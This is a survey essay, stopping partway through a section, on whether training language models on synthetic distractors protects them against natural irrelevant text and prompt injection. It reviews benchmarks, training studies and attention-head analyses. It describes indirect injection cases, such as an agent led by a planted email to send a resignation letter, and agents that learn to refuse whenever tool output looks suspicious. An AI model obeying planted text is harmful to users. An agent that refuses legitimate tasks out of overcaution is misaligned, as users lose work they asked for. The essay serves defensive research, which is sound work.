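# Does training on synthetic distractors protect language models against real irrelevant or hostile text?

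## Distractors, prompt injection and what transfer means

Language models often receive text that is irrelevant to their task. A search engine may return a page on the wrong subject, or a stranger's email may contain a command addressed to any software summarising the inbox. Both are distractors, meaning text in a model's input that does not help with the task and may mislead the model. One common remedy is distractor-augmented fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on examples with distractors inserted and the correct answers unchanged. Writing thousands of distractors by hand is slow, so most are synthetic, meaning that a template, a program or another model generated them. A natural distractor is one that nobody made to distract, such as the off-topic search result. The question is whether training on synthetic distractors transfers, meaning that it also improves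 performance on inputs produced differently from the training examples.

### One stream of text

A model's context is everything it has in front of it when it produces its next piece of output. In a simple chat application the context holds a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the user's request. Many applications add documents retrieved from a search. An AI agent, which is a model that acts through tools such as web search, mail or file access, also accumulates tool outputs, the material those tools return. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, a study of injection training, describe an agent's context at step *t* as

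*H*ₜ = (*s*, *u*, *a*₁ … *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*₁ … *o*ₜ₋₁)

where *s* is the system prompt, *u* the user's task, the *a*'s are the agent's earlier actions and the *o*'s are the tool outputs that came back. The context begins with two trusted items, and each step may then add text written by anyone at all.

All of it reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens (words or word fragments), and the same layers process every token, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains. Developers mark the parts of this sequence, however. In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, special tokens show where each message begins and ends and what role it has. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) describes a run that starts with a system, a developer and a user message, and the surrounding program then adds each tool result as a new message. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the order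 of precedence when instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant, tool.

But the models learned that order in training, and nothing in their architecture prevents a tool message from steering the output. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore treats delimiters and role labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. David C contrasts this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A programmer can send a database query with the user's input kept separate from the command, and the database engine will then never execute that input. A language model has no equivalent because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far.

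Some researchers want to change the model's architecture. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the embeddings of data tokens (the vectors that represent them) so that the model represents data differently from instructions. An ordinary model embeds both the same way. Distractor-augmented fine-tuning keeps the architecture unchanged and relies on learned behavior, so how well the protection transfers to new kinds of text depends on what exactly the model learned.

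### Three kinds of unwanted text

The mildest kind is an irrelevant sentence in a maths problem. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a problem that relates Jessica's age to Claire's and asks how old Jessica is now. The added sentence compares Jessica's age twenty years ago with that of Claire's father. It is true within the story but doesn't affect the answer.

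An off-topic search result is a natural distractor. For example, a user might ask when a bridge in Newcastle upon Tyne opened and the search engine might return a page about Newcastle in Australia. A page that gives the right bridge's length and architect but not its opening date would be more likely to mislead the model. Such a page is a hard negative, meaning a passage that closely resembles the evidence needed but does not contain the answer.

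Prompt injection is text planted in material a model reads, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. It is indirect when it arrives through a document, web page or tool output. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration of an indirect injection, in which an automated attacker put a malicious message in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the message, followed it, and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. Outside researchers also reported to OpenAI a 2025 email injection against ChatGPT that worked half the time in testing.

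These cases require somewhat different abilities. A model can deal with the father's age or the Australian page by judging relevance. A planted instruction may be about the same subject as the user's request, so the model has to work out whose instructions to follow. Learning to skip stray numbers in arithmetic may therefore not teach a model to handle instructions planted in an email.

### The 2023 starting point

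Shi and colleagues measured how irrelevant text affects models' answers to maths problems. They started from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and picked 100 that a model could solve with at least one of their prompting methods. They inserted one irrelevant sentence from a template into each problem, varying whether the sentence stayed on the problem's topic, whether it mentioned people connected with the problem's characters, and whether its number was similar in size to those in the problem. They checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and left the answer unchanged. The dataset, GSM-IC, has 58,052 problems, and they tested two OpenAI models of the time on a sample of 4,000.

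With chain-of-thought prompting, where the prompt includes a worked example that reasons step by step, one of these models (code-davinci-002) solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved only 6% of the problems no matter which sentence was inserted. The best combination of methods tested, which broke each problem into smaller ones and took a majority vote over 20 attempts, reached 45% on this stricter measure.

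Distractors did more harm when they resembled the problem. Under chain-of-thought prompting, the same model got 80.7% right when the added sentence was off-topic and 63.1% when it was on-topic. Two simple changes to the prompt helped a little. Putting an irrelevant sentence into the worked example raised overall accuracy from 72.4% to 76.8%, and telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised it to 77.8%. Accuracy on ordinary problems barely changed.

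Both remedies changed the prompt but not the model's weights, so GSM-IC alone is not evidence about fine-tuning. It did provide a way to generate thousands of distractors. But in the examples that Shi and colleagues print, the irrelevant sentence comes just before the question, so a model trained on enough of them could do well by skipping whatever is in that position. The model would then be relying on a surface cue, which is a feature of wording, format or position that marks the training distractors but has nothing to do with relevance.

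They also made one early comparison with natural clutter, using football reports from the reading-comprehension dataset DROP, which contain many facts that a given question does not need. Telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information raised chain-of-thought accuracy on these reports from 67.4% to 68.9%, a gain of 1.5 points, compared with 5.4 on GSM-IC. The football reports have no clean version for comparison, so we can't tell how many of the remaining errors came from clutter and how many from the difficulty of the questions.

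### How the training works

To build a training example, a developer takes an input *x* with a correct answer *y*, obtains a distractor *d* from a generator *G*, and inserts it:

(*x*, *y*) → (*x* + *d*, *y*), with *d* drawn from *G*

The model is trained to give the output that *x* alone calls for, whatever *d* contains. This target can be wrong if a passage that the developer presumed irrelevant in fact bears on the answer. The generator determines the subject, length, wording and position of every distractor used in training.

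Supervised fine-tuning shows the model the altered input and adjusts its weights to make each token of the correct answer more probable. For agents, He and colleagues record the actions an agent takes when its tool outputs are clean, then train it to take the same actions when those outputs contain an injection.

Preference optimisation uses two responses to the same altered input, one that does the user's task and one that follows the distractor. Training makes the first more probable relative to the second. SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, works this way.

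In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own response or series of actions, and training reinforces whatever scores well. The basic reward that He and colleagues describe is 1 if the agent completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. The agent gets feedback on its own mistakes, which training on recorded actions cannot provide. However, a single score for a long run does not show which step went wrong.

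### Why ignoring is harder than refusing

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to do something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, an outsider tries to turn the system away from what the user wants. A model can respond to a jailbreak by refusing. But if an agent summarizing an inbox refuses to continue because one email contains an injection, the user never gets the summary. That email may also contain a meeting time the summary needs, so the agent has to disregard the injection and keep using the text around it, with no reliable label to show where the injection ends.

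Training can miss this target and still appear to succeed. He and colleagues warn that agents can learn to stop, or to refuse the user, whenever a tool output seems suspicious. Such an agent would score very well on security but be of little use. Researchers therefore need more than one measure, and *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets out three. Its test environment has 97 user tasks and 629 attacked cases in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking applications.

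- **Attack success rate** is the share of attacked cases in which the model carries out the attacker's task.
- **Benign utility** is the share of ordinary, unattacked tasks that the model completes.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of attacked cases in which the model completes the user's task without harmful side effects.

Attack success rate is not enough to judge a guard (a screening component added to the agent), because guards with similar rates can differ in how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes. *CT0* (2026) gives an example from a set of AgentDojo tasks. Without a guard, 16 of 64 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 23 of 32 ordinary tasks. With one guard, 4 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 13 tasks. With another, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks.

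A model can also have a low attack success rate because it is too weak to carry out the attacker's task. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, cut attack success on the easiest AgentDojo tasks from 4.24% to 0.91%, and that adding preference optimisation cut it to zero. Utility under attack rose from 24.85% to 31.82% with supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 28.18% with preference optimisation. Improvement on both measures is a good sign, but the original model completed the user's task in only about a quarter of attacked cases, and a model that weak may well fail at the attacker's task too. Debenedetti and colleagues gave this explanation for their finding that more capable models tended to be easier to attack.

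A static attack is an injection written in advance and not changed in response to the model, while an adaptive attack is revised by the attacker after seeing how the defended model responds. Some researchers also call an attack adaptive if its designer only knows which defence is in place. Debenedetti and colleagues consider a fixed set of attacks unsatisfactory for testing because it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack and little else.

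### Five levels of transfer

Image recognition researchers encountered the difference between synthetic and natural test material some years earlier. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, often behaves differently from robustness to changes that arise in real collections of photographs. Transfer also depends on the type of artificial change. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) cites evidence that robustness to synthetic blur predicts robustness to real blur very well, but also cites experiments in which robustness to the usual synthetic corruptions did not correlate with robustness to natural ones. Asking only whether robustness transfers is therefore too coarse, and for distractors it helps to separate five levels.

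1. **New items from the same generator.** The templates are those used in training, filled with fresh names and numbers.
2. **Changed wording or position.** The distractor has the same content, but someone has paraphrased it, reformatted it or moved it to another part of the input.
3. **Another generator or task.** A different program or person wrote the distractors, or the model has moved from, say, arithmetic to answering questions about documents. A static injection copied from a real incident belongs here.
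4. **Naturally collected clutter.** The unwanted text comes from a real search engine, mailbox or file store, and nobody wrote it to distract.
5. **An attacker who adapts.** Someone tries an injection, watches the defended model respond, and tries again.

The levels are only roughly in order of difficulty. Ordinary clutter, for example, may be easier to ignore than a carefully built synthetic hard negative. Level 5 differs in kind from the others because the attacker searches for weaknesses that the training didn't cover. A single published figure can also span two levels. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained agents on injections collected on one benchmark and tested them on 40 cases from another. They used one static attack (level 3) and two automated attackers that could make roughly 250 attempts per case (level 5). The headline figure was the highest of the three attack success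 rates.

To compare results across levels, one can ask what share of the gain survives:

share of the gain kept = (fall in error on the new inputs) ÷ (fall in error on training-like inputs)

In an invented example, a model gets 40% of questions wrong before training, whether they contain template-made distractors or come with real search results. After training on template-made distractors, its error rate falls to 10% on questions with those distractors and 30% on questions with real search results. These are drops of 30 and 10 points, so one third of the gain transferred to real search results. For prompt injections, the same calculation uses the attack success rate instead of the error rate.

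The ratio can mislead without the raw numbers. If the real search results had caused only 12% errors before training, even a perfect model could have kept at most 40% of the gain (12 ÷ 30). A negative share means that training made the model worse on the new inputs. The ratio also becomes meaningless when the gain on the training-like inputs is tiny, as the 2023 prompting results show. For chain-of-thought prompting with code-davinci-002, the gain on football reports was 28% of the gain on GSM-IC. With the other model and a prompt that breaks problems into parts, the gains were 2.6 points on football reports and 0.4 on GSM-IC, which gives a ratio of 650%.

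There are three views on how far up these levels the gain from training extends. The first is that training teaches a general skill of telling what a task needs from what it does not, so much of the gain should survive a change of source. The second, which draws on research into shortcut learning, is that the model learns the pattern of the training distractors and loses its protection when that pattern changes. The third is that how far the gain extends depends on how varied the training examples are. On this view, protection against injections depends more on variety in attack strategy, meaning how an injection gets the model to obey it, than on variety in wording.

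## The case that training on contrived distractors teaches a general skill

On the first view, solving a word problem that contains an irrelevant sentence takes the same skill as finding the one useful email in a full inbox. If so, developers may as well use whatever training data is easiest to produce.

Synthetic examples are cheap to produce, and a developer who inserts a distractor knows that it is irrelevant, whereas someone has to read a page from a search engine to make sure that it doesn't contain the answer in other words. The correct answers are exact, so a program can grade any number of attempts, and the developer can vary the number of distractors. Synthetic examples can also leave out facts. *From Artificial Needles to Real Haystacks* (Xiong, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2024) trained models only on lists of integers, partly because earlier research had found that training on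 unfamiliar facts may encourage models to make things up. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (Zhao, Yin and Durrett, 2025) argues that some kinds of synthetic data have fewer shortcuts than realistic examples.

### Controlled practice in arithmetic

Shi and colleagues (2023) put one distractor in each problem, and its position was predictable in the printed examples. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) removed both limits with a problem generator called GSM-DC.

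The generator begins with a graph. Each node is a quantity, such as the number of shops on a campus, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second quantity depends on the first. The arrows never form a loop, so a solver can always calculate the quantities in order. The quantities needed to answer the question make up the solution path. The generator then adds nodes off the path, which may depend on quantities on the path. Nothing on the path depends on them, so the answer stays the same. The generator uses templates to turn the graph into sentences, then shuffles the relevant and irrelevant sentences together.

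Suppose campus A has 3 shops, campus B has one more than A, and campus C has as many as A and B together. If the question is about B, the clause about C is a distractor, even though it mentions both quantities that matter. Its position and subject don't mark it as irrelevant, so a model has to detect that B doesn't depend on C.

The program has the solution path, so it can check every line of a model's working. The main measure, step accuracy, counts a solution only if every equation is right and uses only quantities that the model has already defined. Models without special training did badly on this measure. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%.

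Yang and colleagues then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 30,000 problems with up to 15 steps. They compared five training sets. The clean set had no distractors, and the light, medium and hard sets had progressively more. For a two-step problem, the light set had at most two distractors, the medium set three or four, and the hard set five or more. The mixed set combined the levels. The table gives step accuracy in per cent.

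| Training set | Distractors, up to 15 steps | Distractors, 16–22 steps | No distractors, up to 15 steps | No distractors, 16–22 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 35.9 | 13.2 | 82.0 | 17.1 |
| Light | 64.8 | 6.9 | 67.3 | 7.1 |
| Medium | 65.8 | 7.2 | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Hard | 78.0 | 18.6 | 82.3 | 19.9 |
| Mixed | 73.2 | 15.3 | 78.1 | 15.6 |

The model trained on the hard set did best in every column. On problems of up to 15 steps, distractors lowered the clean-trained model's score by 46 points and the hard-trained model's by only 4. The hard-trained model also did just as well as the clean-trained one on problems without distractors. This is what we would expect if demanding practice teaches a general skill.

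The study calls the columns for 16 to 22 steps "out of distribution" only because the solutions are longer than those in training. The templates, vocabulary and distractor generator are the same, so this is still level 1 of the five levels (new items from the same generator).

Hard training raised accuracy on distracted problems by 42 points at the trained lengths and by 5.4 points beyond them, so about 13% of the gain carried over. That ratio understates how well the training transferred, because there was very little to gain on the long problems. GSM-DC limits the size of the graph, so a long solution path leaves little room for distractors. At 16 to 21 steps, "light" means no distractors, "medium" means one and "hard" means two or more. Distractors therefore lowered the clean-trained model's accuracy by only about 4 points on long problems, and hard training more than made up for that.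 All five models fail on these problems mostly because the arithmetic is long. An earlier model trained only on problems of two to seven steps also did much worse as soon as the problems got longer.

Another result suggests that some of what a model learns from distractors carries over to longer problems. Yang and colleagues trained a separate model to score partial solutions, using faulty working on problems of at most 15 steps, and used its scores to guide a search for the answer. Guiding the search this way raised the hard-trained model's accuracy on long problems with distractors from 18.6% to 24.2%.

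The results in the light and medium rows fit this view poorly. These models did worse than the clean-trained one on long problems, and worse by more than 12 points on short problems without distractors. If distractor training teaches a useful skill, a small amount of it should not make a model worse at ordinary arithmetic. All of these results come from one small model, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere, but it is a reason not to assume that any distractor training is better than none.

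Yang and colleagues conclude from the mixed set's results that the difficulty of the distractors matters more than their variety. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the mixed set varied the number of distractors per problem, while one generator wrote all of them from the same templates. A set with several kinds of distractor might have done better.

### Eleven benchmarks, three kinds of noise

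Tests on school arithmetic can't show whether the skill carries over to other subjects. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of tasks. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, draws on eleven existing test sets for answering from documents, reasoning, alignment (for example, whether a model falls back on social stereotypes) and tool use. It has 2,766 questions, each in a clean version and three noisy versions that put unwanted text before the question. One adds random documents, another random conversations between users and chatbots, and the third hard negatives. For most of the test sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the hard negatives and was instructed to stay on the question's topic without changing or revealing the answer.

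All seven models in the study lost accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average fell from 77.8 to 48.0 with hard negatives. The study's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model whose average fell from 32.4 to 6.3. These averages are harmonic means, which a single very low score can lower sharply, and that model scored 0.8 on one of the tool-use tests. An ordinary average of its eleven scores still falls by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

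For training, Lee and colleagues built a second dataset, NoisyInstruct. They started from Nvidia's published training data, which covers maths, code, science, conversation, safety and several languages. Every item has a question and an answer. Some also have a distractor, a hint (a passage of useful background that doesn't give the answer away), or both. The items with neither are meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

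They then compared four remedies: a prompt designed to help models navigate a large body of text, supervised fine-tuning on NoisyInstruct, and two versions of reinforcement learning on the same data. The first version based the reward on the final answer. The second also required the model to mark the information it was relying on, and a judge model gave an extra reward if this matched the helpful passage. The table gives the harmonic means with hard negatives.

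| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Prompting | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer reward | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer and source reward | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning, the most common form of distractor training, hurt both Qwen models considerably. With random documents or conversations, it hurt all three models. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites abilities the model already had. Reinforcement learning on the same data helped, though it did little for the largest model. The extra reward for pointing to the right source added about two points in each case. Because that reward targets the skill the first view describes, the gain is small but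 direct support for that view.

How far these gains count as transfer depends on where the distractors came from. For eight of the eleven test sets, the same procedure produced the hard negatives in training and in testing, so the distractors are at level 1 even though the questions and many of the tasks are new. To check for overlap, Lee and colleagues measured how similar the two datasets are in meaning and found low similarity, about 31% for the hard negatives. This makes it unlikely that the model memorised test material. The distractors could still share a style, because such measures mainly reflect what a text is about, and one model following one set of instructions may write in a recognisable way on every topic.

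The three document-based test sets are more informative because they came with their own hard negatives, which puts them at level 3 (another generator or task) or above. The best remedy raised Qwen3-4B's average score by 3 points on these three sets and 10 on the other eight, the DeepSeek model's by 14 and 16, and Qwen3-30B's by 5 and 1. So all three models still improved when the distractors came from elsewhere, and the largest model improved more. This is probably the study's best evidence for the general-skill view.

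However, the trained models also improved on questions with no distractors, so some of the gain is ordinary improvement at the tasks. Scores on noisy questions alone don't separate this from better resistance to noise.

The other two kinds of noise, random documents and random conversations, fall at different levels. The random documents came from one question-answering collection in training and another in testing. Nobody wrote them to distract, but a program picked them at random, not a search engine, so they fit level 3 better than level 4 (naturally collected clutter). Random conversations are closer to level 1 because the Nvidia data draws partly on WildChat, which also supplied the test conversations, although Lee and colleagues found no conversation in both. For Qwen3-30B, the best remedy gained 2.1 points with random documents and 1.1 with random conversations.

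The training seems to carry over to longer inputs. The reinforcement learning prompts had at most 4,096 tokens, while most test distractors were over 12,000 tokens long.

### Puzzles planted in the prompt

The distractors discussed so far contain no instructions to the model. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies some that do. It tests them on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The attacker inserts an unrelated puzzle into the prompt, along with an instruction that serves the attacker, such as one to pick a particular answer. The attacks were all static and used five types of puzzle: competition maths, programming, logic grids, bracket matching and simple arithmetic.

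Some models lost nearly all their accuracy: DeepSeek-R1's score on MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test, fell from 89.2% to less than 1% when any of the five puzzle types was present. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never scored below 84.9% on the same test. Hard puzzles did not consistently do more harm than easy ones.

To build a training set, Zhang and colleagues took ordinary prompts from a public collection and inserted a random type of puzzle at a random position in each. Three strong reasoning models answered each prompt, and a judge model selected the correct, undistracted answers. The researchers discarded prompts that all three models handled easily. After further filtering, they had about 5,100 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 1,500 pairs of good and bad answers for preference optimisation.

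The researchers trained four models and tested them with three of the puzzle types. Averaged over those types, Qwen-3-8B's accuracy after both stages of training rose from 4.5% to 57.8% on MMLU-Redux, from 28.3% to 76.0% on maths problems, and from 31.5% to 51.1% on a test of tool use. Without any attack, the trained model scored 82.1% on MMLU-Redux, compared with 84.0% before training, so it had not become more resistant by refusing tasks. The puzzles still lowered its accuracy on that test by 24 points.

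Supervised fine-tuning accounts for almost all of this, since it took the model to 55.8% by itself, while preference optimisation alone left it at 4.9%. The training also worked unevenly across models. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gained 9 points on MMLU-Redux but got slightly worse at judging which of two answers was better.

Supervised fine-tuning worked very well here but did a lot of harm in Lee and colleagues' experiments, which is odd. The two studies used different models, tasks and distractors, so any explanation is a guess. One plausible explanation is the quality of the target answers. Zhang and colleagues used a few thousand carefully selected solutions from strong reasoning models, including the reasoning itself, and a model trained to imitate those may forget less of what it already knew.

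The result is weaker evidence of transfer than it first appears. The test questions were new to the model, which is a step towards level 3, but the distractors were familiar. The training set included every puzzle type that appeared in the test, with the same fixed wording around each puzzle, so a model could have learned to recognise that wording. It may also have seen some of the same puzzles. The competition maths questions came from a small pool, the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, an American contest. A better test of the general-skill view would leave one type of puzzle out of training and check whether the model still ignores it. The SecAlign paper comes closer to this, since it reports protection against kinds of injection that its training left out.

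### From number tables to documents

The most direct test of this view is to train a model on wholly artificial data and then give it real text. Xiong and colleagues did this in 2024, with models that are now old. They gave each model a long list of small tables, each pairing a few numbers (the keys) with other numbers (the values), and trained it to report the value of one key and which table it was in. Everything else on the list was a distractor. They trained Mistral 7B on 350 of these exercises, each with 85 tables. GPT-3.5 Turbo could already do this almost perfectly, so they trained it on 150 harder exercises, in which each key was a group of numbers and other keys shared some of them.

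They then tested the models on questions about 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. Before training, GPT-3.5 Turbo did best when that document was near the beginning or the end and tended to miss it in the middle. Training on number tables evened this out, and accuracy improved by 10.5% when the right document was in tenth place. The number tables also worked better than training on roughly the same amount of text from the document questions themselves. The models' scores on general tests hardly changed after training on the tables, whereas training Mistral 7B on three other datasets of long texts lowered its score on a test of factual knowledge by between 2 and 6 points.

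The training transferred from numbers to prose with only a few hundred examples, but the other 19 documents had nothing to do with the question. Xiong and colleagues also tested the models with documents that a search system had picked because they resembled the question. There, the trained Mistral models were not significantly better than the original.

The two results are consistent if the lookup task taught the models to search the whole input evenly. That helps when only one document is on the right subject, but not when a model has to choose between several that are. A key in a number table either matches or it doesn't, so the task gives no practice in making that choice. On this reading, the exercises taught a general skill, but a narrower one than telling relevant text from irrelevant text.

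Zhao and colleagues made a more systematic comparison a year later. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to handle inputs of 32,000 tokens, four times the length they started from. The three real tasks were finding an answer in one of many passages, answering questions that need three facts from different passages, and citing the documents that support a statement. For each task they made several synthetic training sets. Some used realistic sentences and surroundings, some used invented names or repeated filler, and one was purely symbolic, like the number tables. They also trained models on the real task data.

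The table gives F1 scores for Llama 3 8B. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how much of the correct answer the model gives with how much of what it gives is correct.

| Real task | No training | Best synthetic set | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passage holds the answer | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Three facts from different passages | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Citing the supporting documents | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

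Training on synthetic data produced 95% of the gain from real data on the citation task, 83% on the three-fact questions and about 11% on the single-passage questions. With Mistral, training on the best synthetic set led to a higher score on the three-fact questions than training on real data (0.23 versus 0.20).

These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of synthetic data, because they come from the best of five training sets, chosen after seeing the results on the real task. A developer with no real examples would not know which set to use, and no recipe was best for all three tasks. On the single-passage questions, training on the most realistic synthetic set lowered Llama's score from 0.45 to 0.31. For the citation task, surrounding the evidence with other statements on the same topic worked better than repeated filler (0.79 against 0.65), which agrees with the GSM-DC finding that training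 on hard distractors works better. For the three-fact questions, however, filler worked better.

The poor result on single-passage questions seems to contradict Xiong and colleagues, who found that training on number tables worked better than training on real data for a version of the same task. Zhao and colleagues point out that the earlier study used much shorter inputs and fewer training examples. The choice of distractors may also matter, because Zhao and colleagues filled their long inputs with passages that a search system had picked for their resemblance to the question, and number tables had already failed under that condition in 2024. When they trained Llama on number tables, its score rose only from 0.45 to 0.48.

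### The same attention heads, used less well

Zhao and colleagues also looked inside the models, and their findings help explain why synthetic training works as far as it does. Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which control how much each earlier token contributes to what the model produces next. When the model copies part of an answer from its input, some of these heads, called retrieval heads, put their greatest weight on the token it is copying.

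To find these heads, the researchers gave every head *h* a score on each test example:

*S*ₕ = |*G*ₕ ∩ *y*\*| ÷ |*y*\*|

Here *y*\* is the set of tokens in the correct answer, and *G*ₕ is the set of tokens that the head picked out in the input as the model wrote them. If the head picks out three of an answer's four tokens, its score is 0.75. They averaged the scores over many examples and counted any head with an average above zero as a retrieval head. For the citation task, where the answer is just a document number, they used a variant based on attention to the supporting statement.

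After training on real three-fact questions, 129 of Llama 3 8B's 1,024 attention heads counted as retrieval heads, compared with 112 after training on one realistic synthetic set and 74 after training on the symbolic set. About four fifths of the retrieval heads in each synthetic group were also among the 129, whereas chance would give about one in eight. The models whose head scores were closest to those from real training also tended to do best on the real task.

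This is good evidence that training on synthetic data and training on real data affect many of the same components of the model, but weaker evidence that the synthetic training created those components. Retrieval heads already exist in models before any such training, and all the versions of Llama started from the same model, so we would expect a good deal of overlap anyway.

Two further experiments tested whether the heads matter. Switching off the highest-scoring heads hurt performance more than switching off the same number at random, so the model does depend on them. The researchers then replaced the output of some heads in a model trained on synthetic data with the output of the same heads in the model trained on real data. For the model trained on number tables, replacing the output of heads that the two models had in common raised F1 on the single-passage questions from 0.48 to 0.73,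 while replacing the output of randomly chosen heads raised it only to 0.50. So the model had developed the right heads through synthetic training but had not learned to use them properly on real text. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers pass these heads something different when the input is real. On the citation task, however, the same procedure made the best model trained on synthetic data slightly worse.

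The heads also differ between tasks, which counts against a single skill. In Llama, the two question-answering tasks had a similarity of 0.84, where 1 means an identical pattern of scores. The similarity between the single-passage questions and the citation task was 0.44, and it fell to 0.15 for the heads that attend to the supporting statement.

Finally, a retrieval score measures only whether a head finds the words of the answer, not what the model does with the rest of the input. A model could use these heads to find the right meeting time in an email and still obey an instruction someone planted two lines below it.

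## The case that models learn the pattern of the training distractors

A model that does well after distractor training may have learned to judge relevance, or only to recognize the pattern of the training distractors. The argument for the second explanation starts with what the training rewards.

### Two rules with the same loss

Fine-tuning adjusts a model *f* to reduce its average loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the correct answers:

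average loss = mean of loss(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*), with *d* drawn from *G*

Suppose that every distractor from the generator *G* has the same mark, such as a fixed position or a stock phrase, and that no sentence needed for an answer has it. A model can then get the right answers by discarding whatever is irrelevant to the question (a relevance rule) or whatever has the mark (a cue rule). Both rules drop every distractor and keep all the evidence, so they give the same loss.

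Training changes the weights only through this loss, so the examples do not favor learning to judge relevance over learning the distractors' pattern. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise argues that weight updates cannot separate what made a task learnable from what was only correlated with it.

The two rules give different results once the distractors come from a generator that leaves no such mark. A good score at level 1 (new items from the same generator, *G*) can't show which rule a model has learned. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes this as a general problem. One training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in deployment.

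The argument so far shows only that a model could learn the cue rule. If the mark is unreliable, the cue rule will make some errors that the relevance rule would avoid, though very few if the mark is right 99% of the time. The model might also favour the relevance rule before the training starts.

### Ignoring the last sentence

The simplest mark of a synthetic distractor is its position. Suppose each paragraph has five sentences and the generator always adds a distractor as the sixth. The rule "ignore the last sentence" then works every time in training. If a tester moves the distractor to the front, a model following this rule reads the distractor and ignores the last real sentence. If the answer is equally likely to be in any of the five real sentences, the model loses the evidence it needs on one question in five.

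Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, measured how much accuracy models lose by following this rule. They added a distracting sentence to medical exam questions, nearly always as the last sentence of the patient's history. In one question where "teardrop cells" is a wrong option, the added sentence says that the patient's aunt has a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers. They then blocked the model's attention to a chosen sentence, without any training. The table shows the change in Qwen3-8B's accuracy, in points, for distractors that attribute a medical detail to someone other than the patient.

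| Position of the distractor | Blocking the last sentence | Blocking the distractor |
|---|---|---|
| End | +30.9 | +31.7 |
| Middle | −9.1 | +23.4 |
| Beginning | −6.5 | +21.8 |

The two rules scored within a point of each other when the distractor was at the end, but 28 points apart when it was at the beginning. Failing to block the distractor accounted for 21.8 of those points, and blocking real text accounted for the other 6.5. The other two models tested followed the same pattern. Blocking the last sentence raised their scores by 19 to 25 points when that sentence was the distractor and lowered them by 5 to 9 when it was not. But the researchers applied the rule by hand, so these figures don't show that a model would learn it.

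### AddSent and its variants

Evidence that models do learn such rules goes back to 2017, when reading-comprehension models were much smaller and more specialised than today's language models. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, worked with SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which the answer is always a phrase from the paragraph. Their program, AddSent, makes a distractor out of the question itself:

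1. It swaps some words for opposites or near neighbours. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. It picks a fake answer of a suitable type from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
3. It turns the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar and reject sentences that would change the right answer.

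AddSent adds a distractor sentence to the end of the paragraph. If several versions of the sentence pass its check, it uses the one that lowers the model's score the most. The average F1 score of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4 out of 100. People lost only 3.4 points when they saw a randomly chosen version.

Jia and Liang then trained one of these models, BiDAF, from scratch on the original data plus AddSent sentences generated without the crowdworker step. They tested it on AddSent and on a variant, AddSentMod, which puts the distractor at the start of the paragraph and uses different fake answers (for people, "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean"). The table gives F1 scores.

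| Test | Trained on original data | Trained with AddSent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

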